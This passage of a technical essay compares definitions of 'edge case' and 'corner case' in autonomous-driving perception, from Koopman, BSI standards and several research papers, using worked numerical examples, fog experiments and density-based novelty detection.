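The density, β, sets how quickly fog weakens light. The share of light that gets through d metres of fog is e^(−βd), so a camera receives 78% of the light from an obstacle 50 metres away at a density of 0.005, and 37% at 0.02. The lightest fog harmed U3HS the most, while no level made much difference to Prior2Former. So an obstacle in light fog could be an edge case for a car with U3HS but a harmless corner case for a car with Prior2Former.

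A general weakness in fog may not explain the jump in U3HS's false positives. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well each network labelled familiar things in a different set of street photographs. Both networks' scores fell by about seven points out of 100 between the lightest fog and the densest. That comparison doesn't include clear weather, though, and U3HS's false positives jumped between clear weather and light fog.

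The experiment covers only two networks and one collection of obstacles, with a single figure for each level of fog, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone trained the same networks again. The fog is synthetic, and real fog also wets lenses and scatters the light of headlamps. Recalculating the threshold for each level of fog favors the networks, since a car on the road would probably keep the one it had. The figures show that the same combination impaired one system and left another almost unaffected, but not whether this was an emergent effect or plain accumulation.

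### Edge cases as gaps in the training data

By 2026 Koopman had redefined edge cases as things that are missing from the training data or under-represented in it, even if they are common in the world. In his slides he writes, "If the AI is not trained on it, it's an edge case." By this definition, high-visibility vests are an edge case if the training drives avoided roadworks. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Similarly, Schmidt and colleagues say that a corner case, as they use the term, stops being one once developers add it to the training data.

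Koopman's motive is partly practical, as he objects to companies calling an embarrassing incident an edge case to suggest that it is too rare to matter. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, made a similar complaint in July 2026, when it wrote to developers about driverless cars that interfered with emergency services. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the cars had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The regulator wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". It called the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the cars are not good enough at a job they need to do.

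Koopman might well call the same scenes edge cases if the training data had too few of them, and he would agree that the companies must fix the problem, so the disagreement is only about the word. The regulator's contrast makes little sense under the 2019 definition, which defines an edge case as a situation that exposes an insufficiency. By July 2026, however, these failures were hardly unexpected. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles that month that could not identify smoke, and that Waymo had earlier issued a recall after its taxis drove into flooded streets.

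The new definition lets engineers look for gaps in their data before a failure reveals them. But it is unclear what "under-represented" is relative to. Koopman accepts that rare events can be missing from honestly collected data, so he must mean that there are too few examples for the model to learn from, and how many is too few depends on the model. If he meant rarer in the data than in the world, a child who runs into the road in one of every 100,000 real scenes would be fairly represented by one image in 100,000, and a model is unlikely to learn enough from one image.

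You therefore can't tell whether a situation will cause trouble by counting examples of it. SMIRK's detector coped with two unfamiliar human figures but not with unfamiliar cones and spheres. In the fog experiment, both networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs without bad weather, so neither had fog in its training data. Only U3HS had much more trouble with obstacles in fog. Fog is an edge case for both networks by the 2026 definition, but at most for U3HS by the 2019 definition.

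### Whether every mistake is an edge case

In the same essay, Koopman makes the stronger claim that if a driverless car makes a mistake and its equipment is not defective, it has "by definition" encountered an edge case, something on which it was under-trained. He expects objections, and says in a footnote that he thinks they are really about whether the training can be improved.

The claim that a car failed because its model was under-trained is a testable claim about causes if engineers can identify the under-training before the failure, for example by counting training examples. If the failure itself is the proof of under-training, the claim can't be tested and explains nothing, because it only restates that the car failed.

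The testable reading has clear counterexamples, such as wrong labels. Suppose road workers appear in 10,000 of 100,000 training images, but the people who drew the rectangles left them out because they thought the task was about ordinary pedestrians. The model learns that a person in a high-visibility jacket is not a pedestrian. Workers are common in the data, and adding another 10,000 images labeled the same way would reinforce the mistake.

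The training objective can be wrong even when the labels are right. Suppose a dim shape at dusk is a person 30% of the time, and the data contains 50,000 correctly labelled examples of it. If training treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best policy is to ignore the shape, which means missing a person 30% of the time. If a miss is actually ten times as bad as a false alarm, ignoring the shape has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, while braking has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the car should brake. More examples would make the 30% estimate more precise, but the car would still learn to ignore the shape.

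A model can also be too small to represent the right rule. Imagine a road worker's sign with "stop" on one side and "slow" on the other. Let x be 0 or 1 depending on the direction a car comes from, and y be 0 or 1 depending on which way the worker has turned the sign. The car must stop when x and y are equal, and may go when they differ. A very small model computes

score = c + ax + by

and stops the car if the score is above 0. The scores for the two stopping cases are c and c + a + b, which add up to 2c + a + b. The scores for the two going cases are c + a and c + b, which add up to the same total. The stopping scores would both have to be positive and the going scores both zero or negative, which is impossible if their totals are equal. A million examples of each case would not help. Adding a term for x × y would, just as the score for the pedestrian needed a term for ice × sun.

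Koopman could reply that adequate training includes correct labels, a suitable objective and a large enough model. The phrase in his slides, "insufficiently addressed in training", is broad enough to include these. But then "under-trained" covers everything that might be wrong with a learned model, and the claim is nearly true by definition and therefore uninformative.

Even that reply doesn't cover every mistake. If Volvo's engineers wrote the rule about feet by hand, as the accounts suggest, the kangaroo exposed a flaw in their geometry that no amount of training data would have fixed. Koopman's slides describe another case, from January 2026, in which a robotaxi in Austin sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether a school bus with active signals was in view. The assistant wrongly said no, and the robotaxi drove past the stopped bus. The wrong answer came from a person,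 although the car may have needed help because of a gap in its training.

The 2019 test handles all of these more easily, because it requires only that the situation unexpectedly expose a defect of any kind. Under-representation is then a common cause of edge cases, and probably the first to check in a learned system. Keeping the cause out of the definition matters because different causes need different repairs. More images might fix a detector that was trained without images of high-visibility jackets, but the detector trained on wrong labels needs those labels corrected.

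## Other definitions in standards and research

Koopman's definition is one of several, so a company's report that it found 500 corner cases last year means little unless you know which definition it used. Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* that there was no universally accepted definition of a corner case. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) reported the same problem with "edge case" in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*.

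Competing definitions of "corner case" refer to different kinds of things. Some describe conditions in the world, such as an icy junction. Others describe failures of a system, such as missing a pedestrian, and others describe samples that would be useful for training, such as a photograph worth labelling.

### Conditions in the world

The British standards body BSI defines both terms by conditions, which it calls parameter values, regardless of how a car responds. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) describes an edge case as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". BSI's *Corner case* (2020) describes a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more such values. An elephant in a city street is therefore an edge case in BSI's sense even for a car that brakes for it without trouble.

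BSI's first version, from January 2020, defined an edge case as a scenario whose extreme or rare conditions tested the limits of what the system could do. It defined a corner case as a scenario with two or more values that the system could handle separately but that together formed a rare condition and challenged the system. By June 2020 BSI had removed the mention of the system from both definitions, and it has not reappeared in the next three versions.

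Under the January 2020 definition, a worse car could, oddly, have fewer corner cases. Suppose one car can handle ice or a low sun but struggles with both at once, while a worse car can't drive on ice at all. An icy road with a low sun is then a corner case only for the better car, because the worse one fails on ice alone. The worse car's trouble with ice would count as an edge case. Under the later wording, the same scenario has the same name for both cars.

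These definitions were still in the fifth version of the vocabulary, BSI's *Connected and automated mobility* (2023). BSI withdrew that version in March 2025, and the sixth has replaced it. The new version defines 131 terms and reflects Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to BSI's *Connected and automated mobility (CAM) vocabulary*. A contract that relies on either term should name the version, since BSI expects the vocabulary's wording to change from time to time.

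The wording is also inconsistent. A note to the edge case entry describes a corner case as a combination of rare values, but the corner case entry requires only that the combination be rare. In a hypothetical example, the sun shines in 40% of driving minutes, rain falls in 10%, and both happen at once in 0.2%. Sunshine with rain is then a corner case under the definition but not under the note, because neither sunshine nor rain is rare.

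The definition also makes it hard to keep the two terms apart. A combination can't occur more often than its rarest part:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If an elephant is in the road in one minute out of a billion, an elephant on a dry road is at least as rare. So every scenario that contains an edge case also contains a corner case, unless the definition limits corner cases to combinations of individually common values. That limit would bring BSI's definition close to Koopman's, but the note suggests that BSI doesn't intend it.

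Under BSI's definitions, whether a situation is an edge case or a corner case doesn't depend on the car, but it can depend on how someone wrote the list of parameters. If "icy" is a value of the parameter "road surface", an icy road in a warm country is an edge case. If the list has temperature and moisture instead, the same road is a corner case, because it combines a temperature below freezing with a wet surface.

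Vater, Sonntag and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case and Corner Case*, also distinguish cases that involve one condition from cases that involve several. According to Rahmani and colleagues' description of the proposal, an edge case has a single parameter at its boundary, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case combines normal values, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Vater and colleagues also take novelty into account, so e-scooters could be an edge case when they first appeared, even if they were not rare.

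Rahmani and colleagues adopt a definition of an edge case as a novel or rare situation that "still needs specific design attention" and will occur often enough in a full fleet to be a problem. This is almost Koopman's wording, but it drops his condition that the design process has missed the situation. Volvo's kangaroo would therefore have remained an edge case until the engineers had a fix, however well they understood the problem. This settles whether known, unfixed defects count as edge cases, but the definition no longer requires surprise.

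The adopted wording also mentions neither a single parameter nor a boundary. Rahmani and colleagues then describe the combination of high speed, low visibility and a sharp turn as an edge case, although by the distinction they have just explained it should be a corner case. Their survey covers both terms together because other authors use them interchangeably. Treating them together does little harm in a survey of methods, since a method that finds one kind of situation will often find the other, but it would be a poor basis for counting either kind.

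### Failures of the system

Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021), in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, define a corner case as an input that makes the AI behave unexpectedly or incorrectly. Their survey has authors from BMW, Volkswagen, Bosch and other companies and institutes. They mention that the term can also mean a rare combination of input values, but decide against using it that way. They note that some corner cases are specific to one type or layout of network.

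This is close to what Koopman calls an edge case, so two engineers could agree on every detail of a failure while one calls it a corner case and the other an edge case.

The definition is broader than Koopman's, though, because an incorrect response counts even if everyone expected it. SMIRK's 191 missed pedestrians and 444 false alarms would all be corner cases, and would remain so after the developers had studied them. Changing the detection threshold would also probably change the number of corner cases, even with the same images and network parameters.

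An input can also come close to causing a failure without causing one. Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, include such inputs. Their definition is for models that sort inputs into classes. With δ for a small change to the input x, and ε for the largest change allowed, the corner cases are

{ x : DL(x + δ) ≠ label(x) }, where 0 < |δ| ≤ ε

DL is the class that the model chooses, and label(x) is the true class. Suppose a model reports a pedestrian whenever its score is above 0, and a permitted change can move the score by up to 0.3. A photograph of a pedestrian that scores 2.0 is not a corner case, because its score can't fall below 1.7. One that scores 0.2 is a corner case even though the model classifies the original correctly, because its score can fall to −0.1. One that scores −1.5 is also a corner case, because the model is wrong both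 before and after the change.

The formula is ambiguous about whether one harmful change is enough or every permitted change must give the wrong class. One must be enough, because Ouyang and colleagues intend to include correctly classified inputs near the boundary between classes. The number of corner cases then depends heavily on the size of ε. If permitted changes could move the score by 2.5, all three photographs would be corner cases. When Ouyang and colleagues measure how many corner cases their detector catches, they count only misclassified inputs, which would exclude the photograph that scores 0.2.

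Unlike the previous two definitions, the one by Bolte and colleagues takes account of whether the failure matters. They define a corner case as a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. They reason that a system that can predict a critical situation can respond to it suitably. An aircraft that suddenly enters the picture may be unpredictable, but it is usually irrelevant to driving, as is a pedestrian who behaves erratically far from the car and its path.

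Their prototype makes "relevant" precise in a simple way. A network predicts each video frame from the frames before it, and the prototype compares the prediction with the actual frame. It ignores errors except on eight kinds of object that can move, including people, cars and bicycles. It then multiplies the squared error at each remaining pixel by

1 − h / (H − 1)

where H is the number of rows in the image and h is the pixel's row, counted from 0 at the bottom. In an image with 256 rows, the factor is 0.8 in row 51 and 0.2 in row 204. The same error therefore counts four times as much low in the picture, where objects are usually nearer. On a street video from Stuttgart, the highest score went to a woman who crossed the road on a bend. That is encouraging, but Bolte and colleagues had no labelled corner cases to test against, so they couldn't measure how many the prototype missed.

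Houben and colleagues summarise this definition as a failure to detect a relevant object. That is not quite right, because a car may detect a pedestrian and still not foresee that she will step into the road. A pallet lying in the lane is easy to predict from one frame to the next, but the prototype would ignore it even if the car were about to hit it, because a pallet is not among the eight kinds of object.

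The prototype also measures how difficult an input is for its own prediction network, which may differ from how difficult it is for the driving software. Its output is best understood as a warning of possible failure. Under Houben's definition, a corner case exists only once the system behaves incorrectly or unexpectedly.

### Value for training

A team that records thousands of hours of driving can afford to label only a small part of it. It needs to know which samples would improve the model most, and some researchers define corner cases accordingly. The most explicit version combines the probability of a mistake with its importance. A sample x is a corner case if

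min over ŷ of Σ p(y | x) · w · L(ŷ, y) > τ

The sum covers every possible right answer y, and p(y | x) is the probability that y is right for this sample. L(ŷ, y) is the loss from answering ŷ when the right answer is y, and "min" means that the model gives the answer with the lowest expected loss. The weight w expresses how relevant the sample is to the task, and can depend on the sample, the right answer and the context, such as the distance to an object. The engineers choose the threshold τ.

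Let the loss be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected loss is then the probability that the best answer is wrong. Here are three invented samples, with weights that depend only on the kind of object and its distance:

| Sample | Probability that the best answer is right | Expected loss | Weight | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 8 metres ahead | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
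| Pedestrian 150 metres ahead | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Faded speed sign, either 30 or 80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 3 | 1.35 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the near pedestrian and the sign are corner cases and the distant pedestrian is not. Without the weights, the near pedestrian would come last, and any threshold low enough to include it would also include the other two. The weights let a fairly confident answer about a person directly in front of the car count for more than an uncertain one about someone far away.

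Unlike Schmidt and colleagues' definition, which depends on how probable an input is under the training distribution, this one also takes consequences into account. But an input with high expected loss isn't always useful for training. A model may be uncertain because it was trained on too few similar examples, in which case more would help, or because the image doesn't contain the answer. If the sign is so faded that nobody could do better than 55%, another thousand photographs of equally faded signs won't help the model read it.

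Taken strictly, the formula wrongly selects the sign, where more data can't improve the model's answer, over the near pedestrian, where more data would make the model surer. If p(y | x) is the true probability, the expected loss of the best answer is the loss that would remain after perfect training. Suppose a model with enough experience would be 99% sure of the pedestrian. The pedestrian's true weighted loss is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, which is below the threshold, while the sign's loss stays at 1.35.

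Subtracting the true loss from the loss the model currently estimates would make more sense. The difference is the part due to the model's inexperience, which is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 for the pedestrian and zero for the sign. However, nobody knows the true probabilities, so engineers have to estimate how much of a model's uncertainty is due to inexperience, and those estimates can be wrong too.

Another weakness of using the model's own probabilities is that the definition can miss confident mistakes, which are the worst kind. Suppose a road worker is standing 8 metres ahead and the model gives only a 2% probability that the shape is a pedestrian. The weighted loss is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, so the definition does not count this as a corner case. Engineers can calibrate a model, adjusting its scores so that answers given a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time. This helps on data similar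 to the data used for the adjustment, but may fail on the unfamiliar inputs the engineers are looking for.

### Five situations under three definitions

The table applies BSI's definitions, Houben's definition and the weighted loss to the same situations to show how the definitions differ. The weights and threshold are the same as before. The car and its probabilities are invented. Road workers and faded signs are common where the car drives, and "close" means 8 metres ahead.

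| Situation and response | BSI | Houben and colleagues | Weighted loss | Do the verdicts conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian close ahead. The model is 97% sure, and the car brakes. | Corner case | Not a corner case | 0.3, not a corner case | Yes |
| A road worker close ahead. The model gives a 2% probability of a pedestrian, and the car drives on. | Neither | Corner case | 0.2, not a corner case | Yes |
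| A faded speed sign. The model is 55% sure of its reading, which is right. | Neither | Not a corner case | 1.35, corner case | Yes |
| A person in a bear costume close ahead. The model gives a 40% probability of a pedestrian, and the car drives on. | Edge case | Corner case | 4.0, corner case | Only over the word |
| A pedestrian close ahead on a dry, clear day. The model is 99% sure, and the car brakes. | Neither | Not a corner case | 0.1, not a corner case | No |

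Each approach picks out two of the five situations, but only the bear costume is on all three lists. Three companies, each using a different approach, could all report two unusual cases from the same drive but describe mostly different events.

The totals would also change for different reasons. If engineers fixed the detector so that it recognised road workers and people in costumes, Houben's total would fall from two to zero, while BSI's would stay at two. A count of failures can therefore show that a car is improving, while a count of conditions can show only what the car has encountered. The count of conditions will keep growing as the car drives further, however good the software becomes.

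Labelling can change the weighted loss without any change to the car. Once somebody labels the road worker as a pedestrian, the team knows the model's answer is wrong. The loss is then 1 instead of the estimated 0.02, and the weighted loss rises from 0.2 to 10. The team would then certainly want more pictures of road workers, but it needed a person's label to find that out.

Even definitions based on failure can classify the same case differently. The faded sign is not a corner case under Houben and colleagues' definition, because the car read it correctly. It probably is one under Ouyang and colleagues' definition, because the right answer scored only 55% and a small change to the image could easily make the wrong answer score higher.

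### What each kind of definition is good for

BSI wrote its vocabulary for insurers, regulators and legislators as well as manufacturers, and these readers have good reason to want terms that don't depend on a particular system. A regulator who wants every manufacturer to test the same difficult situations has to list them before seeing all the cars. If each manufacturer listed its own cars' failures instead, the lists would differ, and a manufacturer that tested less would have a shorter one.

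The regulator's list may miss the defects. Traffic cones are ordinary objects on real roads, so a cone on its own is neither an edge case nor a corner case in BSI's sense, yet SMIRK raised false alarms for cones. To catch weaknesses like this, regulators would have to test cars in ordinary conditions as well as rare ones.

A developer with a failing car needs to know what it gets wrong, whether or not the conditions are rare. Houben's definition suits this purpose, but it can't supply a list of tests in advance, because nobody knows what an untested car will get wrong. It also can't compare two cars fairly unless they face the same tests. A car that fails 300 times on quiet suburban roads may be much worse than one that fails 300 times in a city snowstorm. If every error counts equally, a false alarm about a statue far from the road matters as much as failing to detect a child. Bolte and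 colleagues avoid this by requiring relevance, but somebody then has to decide what is relevant.

The weighted loss requires even more such decisions. The weights of 10, 3 and 1 in the example are a matter of judgement, and changing one can change how a sample is classified. If engineers raised the distant pedestrian's weight from 1 to 2.5, the weighted loss would rise from 0.4 to 1.0 and the sample would become a corner case. A company could make its total look better or worse by adjusting the weights.

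Engineers can make the weights less arbitrary by basing them on something measurable, such as the inverse of the time the car would take to reach the object. At a constant speed, the pedestrian 8 metres ahead would then have about 19 times the weight of the one 150 metres ahead, instead of 10 times. But deciding how much a misread speed sign matters compared with a missed pedestrian requires an estimate of the harm each mistake would cause, which time to collision doesn't provide.

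The objection to hand-chosen weights is serious, but giving every sample a weight of 1 is also a choice. It is a bad one, because it counts an error about a person 150 metres away as much as an error about a person directly ahead. It seems better to publish the weights with the results so that others can recalculate the total using their own.

The other definitions contain similar choices that are easier to overlook. Ouyang and colleagues have to choose ε, and Bolte and colleagues chose which eight kinds of object to include. BSI's definitions depend on what counts as "rare" but give no figure for it. Rahmani and colleagues argue that any such threshold depends on the system's capabilities, its operating domain, the regulations and the organisation's safety goals. If so, even BSI's terms depend partly on the system once somebody uses them to count. At the invented rates used earlier for the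 icy road, ice and a low sun coincide in one driving minute in a thousand. One engineer could call that rare and another a normal part of winter, and both would be following BSI's definition.

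## What is new to a person and what is new to a model

A situation is rare or new relative to earlier experience. A kangaroo beside the road is new to a driver from Gothenburg but not to one from Canberra. A person and a model also have different experience, and that alone can make different things new to them. This could happen even if both had seen the same pictures, because they may rely on different properties of those pictures.

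### Why novelty depends on description

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An input is new only in comparison with past inputs.
2. Every comparison relies on a description, which settles which differences count.
3. People and models use different descriptions.
4. So the same input can be new to a person and familiar to a model, or the other way round.

No two photographs of a street have identical pixels, so every photograph would be new if every difference counted. Calling some photographs new and others familiar means counting some differences and ignoring the rest. A comparison therefore needs a description of the photographs that includes only the differences that count.

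In an invented example, a thousand training photographs each have at most five pedestrians and a contrast between 40 and 60 on a scale of 100. A photograph with two pedestrians and a contrast of 30 has a familiar number of pedestrians but a new level of contrast. The reverse is true of a photograph with twelve pedestrians and a contrast of 50.

People judge what is new mostly by the objects and events they recognise, while what is new to a model depends on whatever features helped it predict in training, which may include contrast. The two can therefore disagree, but they won't always, because different descriptions can agree on what is new. For example, a record high temperature in Celsius is also a record high in Fahrenheit.

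The human side of the comparison is hard to measure, because nobody can look through a person's past experience as an engineer can look through a training set. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, conclude that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people. They measure instead how much harder a distorted picture is to recognise than a normal one:

Δ = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on normal pictures) / s

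The score is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is a participant's accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of the scores on normal pictures. In an invented example, accuracies of 95% on normal pictures and 80% on blurred ones give scores of 2.94 and 1.39. If s is 0.5, Δ is (1.39 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −3.1. Δ puts very different distortions on one scale, so a blurred photograph and one reduced to its fine detail can count as equally hard.

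However, difficulty and novelty are different. An elephant in a city street is new to most drivers but very easy to recognise, while heavy rain at night is familiar but hard to see through. To judge novelty, we still have to ask what observers recognise and whether they have met it before.

### Low probability under the training data

Schmidt and colleagues define novelty for a model without asking people at all. In their sense of the term, a new input x with the correct label y is a corner case if

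P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. This makes "corner case" another name for an out-of-distribution input.

They distinguish two kinds of corner case. A semantic corner case is new content in a familiar-looking image, such as an aeroplane on a normal street. The label "aeroplane" has almost no probability, but the image as a whole still resembles the training images. A covariate corner case is familiar content in an unfamiliar-looking image, such as the usual cars and houses in fog. The image has almost no probability, even though all its labels are common. Their training set, Cityscapes, has no aeroplanes or bad weather, so an aeroplane in fog would be both kinds.

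The definition also covers cases that are neither of these two kinds. For example, a bus might have a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on its side. The pixels look like many pedestrians in the training data, and "bus" is a common label, but pixels like these have never had the label "bus". So P(x) and P(y) are both well above zero, while P(x, y) is close to zero. Checks for strange-looking images or unknown objects would both miss this case.

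More basically, the formula can't be taken literally. The distribution of n training images gives each image a probability of 1/n and everything else a probability of zero. Every new photograph would then be a corner case, even the next frame of a training video. To avoid this, engineers have to spread each training image's probability over similar images. But images are similar only under some description, so engineers who use the formula still have to choose one.

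### One set of data, two densities

The choice can change which inputs look unusual even when no information is lost. Let x be a car's speed as a fraction of its top speed, and assume every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The density of x is then 1 everywhere, so no speed is more unusual than another. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a second engineer records z = x² instead. Each number can be calculated from the other.

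To convert a density from x to z, divide it by the slope of z at that point, which is 2x:

density of z = 1 / (2x)

The density in z is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The two speeds are equally dense in x, but the slower one is nine times denser in z because squaring stretches the scale at high speeds. Speeds from 0.10 to 0.11 make up 1% of the data, as do speeds from 0.90 to 0.91. In z, the slower band is 0.0021 wide and the faster one 0.0181, so the faster 1% is spread much more thinly. An engineer who flags any density below 0.6 will flag the fast car if she uses z, but nothing if she uses x.

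*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that if the density of the data is above zero everywhere, it can be made to equal any continuous score that stays above some positive number, through a reversible change in how the data is described. This holds even for a score that ranks the most ordinary images lowest. The proof assumes that the density is known exactly, so the problem does not come from estimating it badly.

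They also give an example with coloured pixels, each described by its red, green and blue values. Nearly all the pixels are black, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10. About one in 1,001 is white, with values between 255 and 256, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. (Their text prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but only 1/1001 gives the densities they report.) Density is the share of pixels divided by the volume they occupy:

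| Pixels | Share | Volume | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | nearly all | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 0.001 |
| White | 1 in 1,001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Dark grey | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 |

Anyone looking at the picture would pick out the white dots. Measured by density, white pixels are exactly as ordinary as black ones, and the only outliers are dark grey pixels that a person could hardly tell from black.

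The result doesn't apply to a density of exactly zero, which stays zero however one rescales the data. An input that could never have come from the training distribution is therefore new under every reversible description. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that this helps much, since adding even slight random noise to the images makes every density positive. The definition used by Schmidt and colleagues also requires only that the probability be nearly zero, and rescaling the data can change whether a density is close to zero.

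The probability of a chosen range doesn't depend on the scale. Speeds between 0.90 and 0.91 make up 1% of the data whether an engineer records x or z. For the same reason, we can say that the road is icy in 2% of driving minutes without mentioning a scale. But somebody had to decide what counts as icy, which is again a choice of description.

Engineers can also divide the density of the data by the density of unusual inputs. Changing from x to z divides both densities by 2x, so their ratio stays the same. However, engineers have to guess what unusual inputs will be like.

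A learned model's own features are an obvious way to describe its inputs, since inputs with similar features tend to get similar outputs. Using them narrows the choice of description a good deal, but the scale of each feature is still arbitrary. If one feature is multiplied by 100 and the weights that the next layer applies to it are divided by 100, every output of the network stays the same. But that feature now dominates the distance between any two images, and so affects which of them are far from the training data.

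### Where people and models disagree

The table gives an example of each combination. Each entry names both the situation and the model, because the same situation could belong in a different part of the table for another model.

| | New to the model | Familiar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| **New to a person** | A bear in a residential street, for a model trained on ordinary traffic | A car painted to look like a slice of pizza, for a model that uses only shapes from a laser scanner |
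| **Familiar to a person** | Light haze, a slightly unfocused lens or a different camera, for a model trained on sharp, clear images from one camera | A road worker, for a model trained on 10,000 images of road workers with the wrong labels |

The bear comes from a list of examples in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021). People and models will often agree that such cases are new, but ordinary objects can also be unknown to a model. Schmidt and colleagues show example photographs in which two networks mark a bear and a frisbee as unknown, though most people would find only the bear surprising.

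The best-known examples of things that are new only to a model come from changes in image quality. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, added simulated haze and defocus to photographs. To make the effects more realistic, they used pairs of images from two cameras to work out how far away things were, since haze hides distant objects more than near ones. In some cases performance dropped catastrophically after changes that people could barely perceive. Koopman, a co-author, stressed in a blog post of the same title (2018) that ordinary blur or haze can be enough to cause this, without an adversarial attack, which is an alteration calculated to fool the model. The systems are old now, but they show the mechanism clearly. The pictures kept nearly everything a person uses to recognise someone, so the changes must have disturbed something else the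 detectors relied on.

Other things are new to a model because nobody recorded them. Koopman's examples include winter coats for a model trained in summer and shorts for one trained in winter. A person who had seen only the summer recordings would also find the coats new, so the disagreement between people and the model comes from different experience. Shown a hazy image, the same person would probably say it was the same street on a slightly hazy day. That disagreement comes from different descriptions of the same image, and more clear images wouldn't remove it.

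The same distinction applies to things that are new only to people. The pizza car is new to a pedestrian but not to a laser-based model, because the model's description of the car leaves out paint (assuming it also ignores how strongly the surface reflects). In other cases the model has been trained on things that people have not seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, distorted photographs in six highly artificial ways, for example by rebuilding them from small tiles of other pictures or from bent vertical lines. They then trained a large image model further on more than 336,000 of these distorted pictures. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the tiled pictures and from 51.2% to 93.6% on the bent lines, while its accuracy on normal photographs hardly changed. The distortions were now familiar to the model, though they would still look bizarre to anyone seeing them for the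 first time.

The mislabelled road workers show that a model can fail on an input that is new to neither people nor the model. In practice, it may be hard to tell which cell of the table a failure belongs to. Koopman's 2018 slides show that a detector missed one person beside a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Both scenes are ordinary to a human observer. Whether they were new to the detector depends on how many people stood beside poles or in front of dark vehicles in its training images, and on whether its features captured the background.

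### The traffic jam as an anomaly

Published lists of corner cases tend to mix what is new to a person with what is new to a model. Breitenstein and colleagues sort their examples into levels, from single pixels up to whole traffic scenarios. One group, "collective anomalies", consists of known objects in unusual quantities, and includes both a street demonstration and a major traffic jam in the evening rush hour.

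A rush-hour jam is ordinary for a commuter and may be ordinary for a car too. Schmidt and colleagues, writing in 2025, object that the Level 3 systems sold by BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams. Level 3 systems drive the car in limited conditions until they prompt the driver to take over. An empty motorway would be an anomaly for a model trained on recordings from such a system.

Other examples on the same list are there because they are new to the model. A railway crossing with open gates is a "novel scenario" because the perception software has not encountered one before, although the list rates it as harmless. Joining a motorway is also novel for a model whose data included lane changes and turns but no slip roads. Both are routine for drivers. A cyclist whom the car must overtake is on the list for a third reason, because the situation is risky even though it was in the training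 data. The examples are useful as a checklist, but a count of how many a car encountered last year would combine situations listed for three different reasons.

Even for objects in unusual places, what counts as a corner case depends on the model. Breitenstein and colleagues' list of corner cases includes a tree that a storm has blown onto the road. A network that recognises trees by their leaves and branches, wherever they are in the picture, will handle this tree like any other. For a network that also relies on position and has learned that trees stand at the side of the road, the fallen tree may be as strange as an unknown object. Schmidt and colleagues make this point about known objects in general and conclude that such scenes are not corner cases for a model that ignores location.

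### Measuring what is new to a model

Schmidt and colleagues tested whether software can detect when a whole image is new to a model. They used U3HS, one of the two networks from the fog experiment. Its first part, the encoder, turns an image into a grid of features. They averaged each feature over the grid to get one list of numbers per image. They then fitted a smooth density to the lists from the training images. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its density under this fit is low.

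Their main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

The density score separated Cityscapes from A2D2, another driving dataset, with an AUROC of 99.86%, even though Schmidt and colleagues chose A2D2 to represent a minor change. A2D2 comes from Germany, as does most of Cityscapes. A person comparing the two might learn to tell them apart by their colours or framing, but would not find the places in A2D2 strange to drive in. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the separation, though the camera is an obvious candidate.

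The AUROC was only 67.8% on Cityscapes photographs with light computer-generated fog, which changed the weather but not the streets or the camera. The fog had a density of 0.005, which lets through about 5% of the light from an object 600 metres away, so a person would notice it mainly in the distance. Most people asked what was different about a drive would mention fog before the make of the camera, but the network's features rank the change of camera above the fog.

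They also tried a different novelty score, the network's own uncertainty about its labels, averaged over all the pixels of an image. They calculated this for U3HS and Prior2Former, and both scores performed badly:

| Images compared with Cityscapes | Feature density, U3HS | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, Prior2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2D2 | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| Indian streets | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
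| Real fog, rain, snow and night | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |

A figure below 50% means that the ranking is mostly backwards. U3HS gave a randomly chosen Indian street image a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen Cityscapes image about nine times out of ten. Reversing the ranking wouldn't work in general, because for Prior2Former it would improve the results on A2D2 but worsen them on the Indian streets. Schmidt and colleagues blame the averaging, which discards where in the picture the uncertainty is, and the uncertainty scores, which are designed to find small unknown objects.

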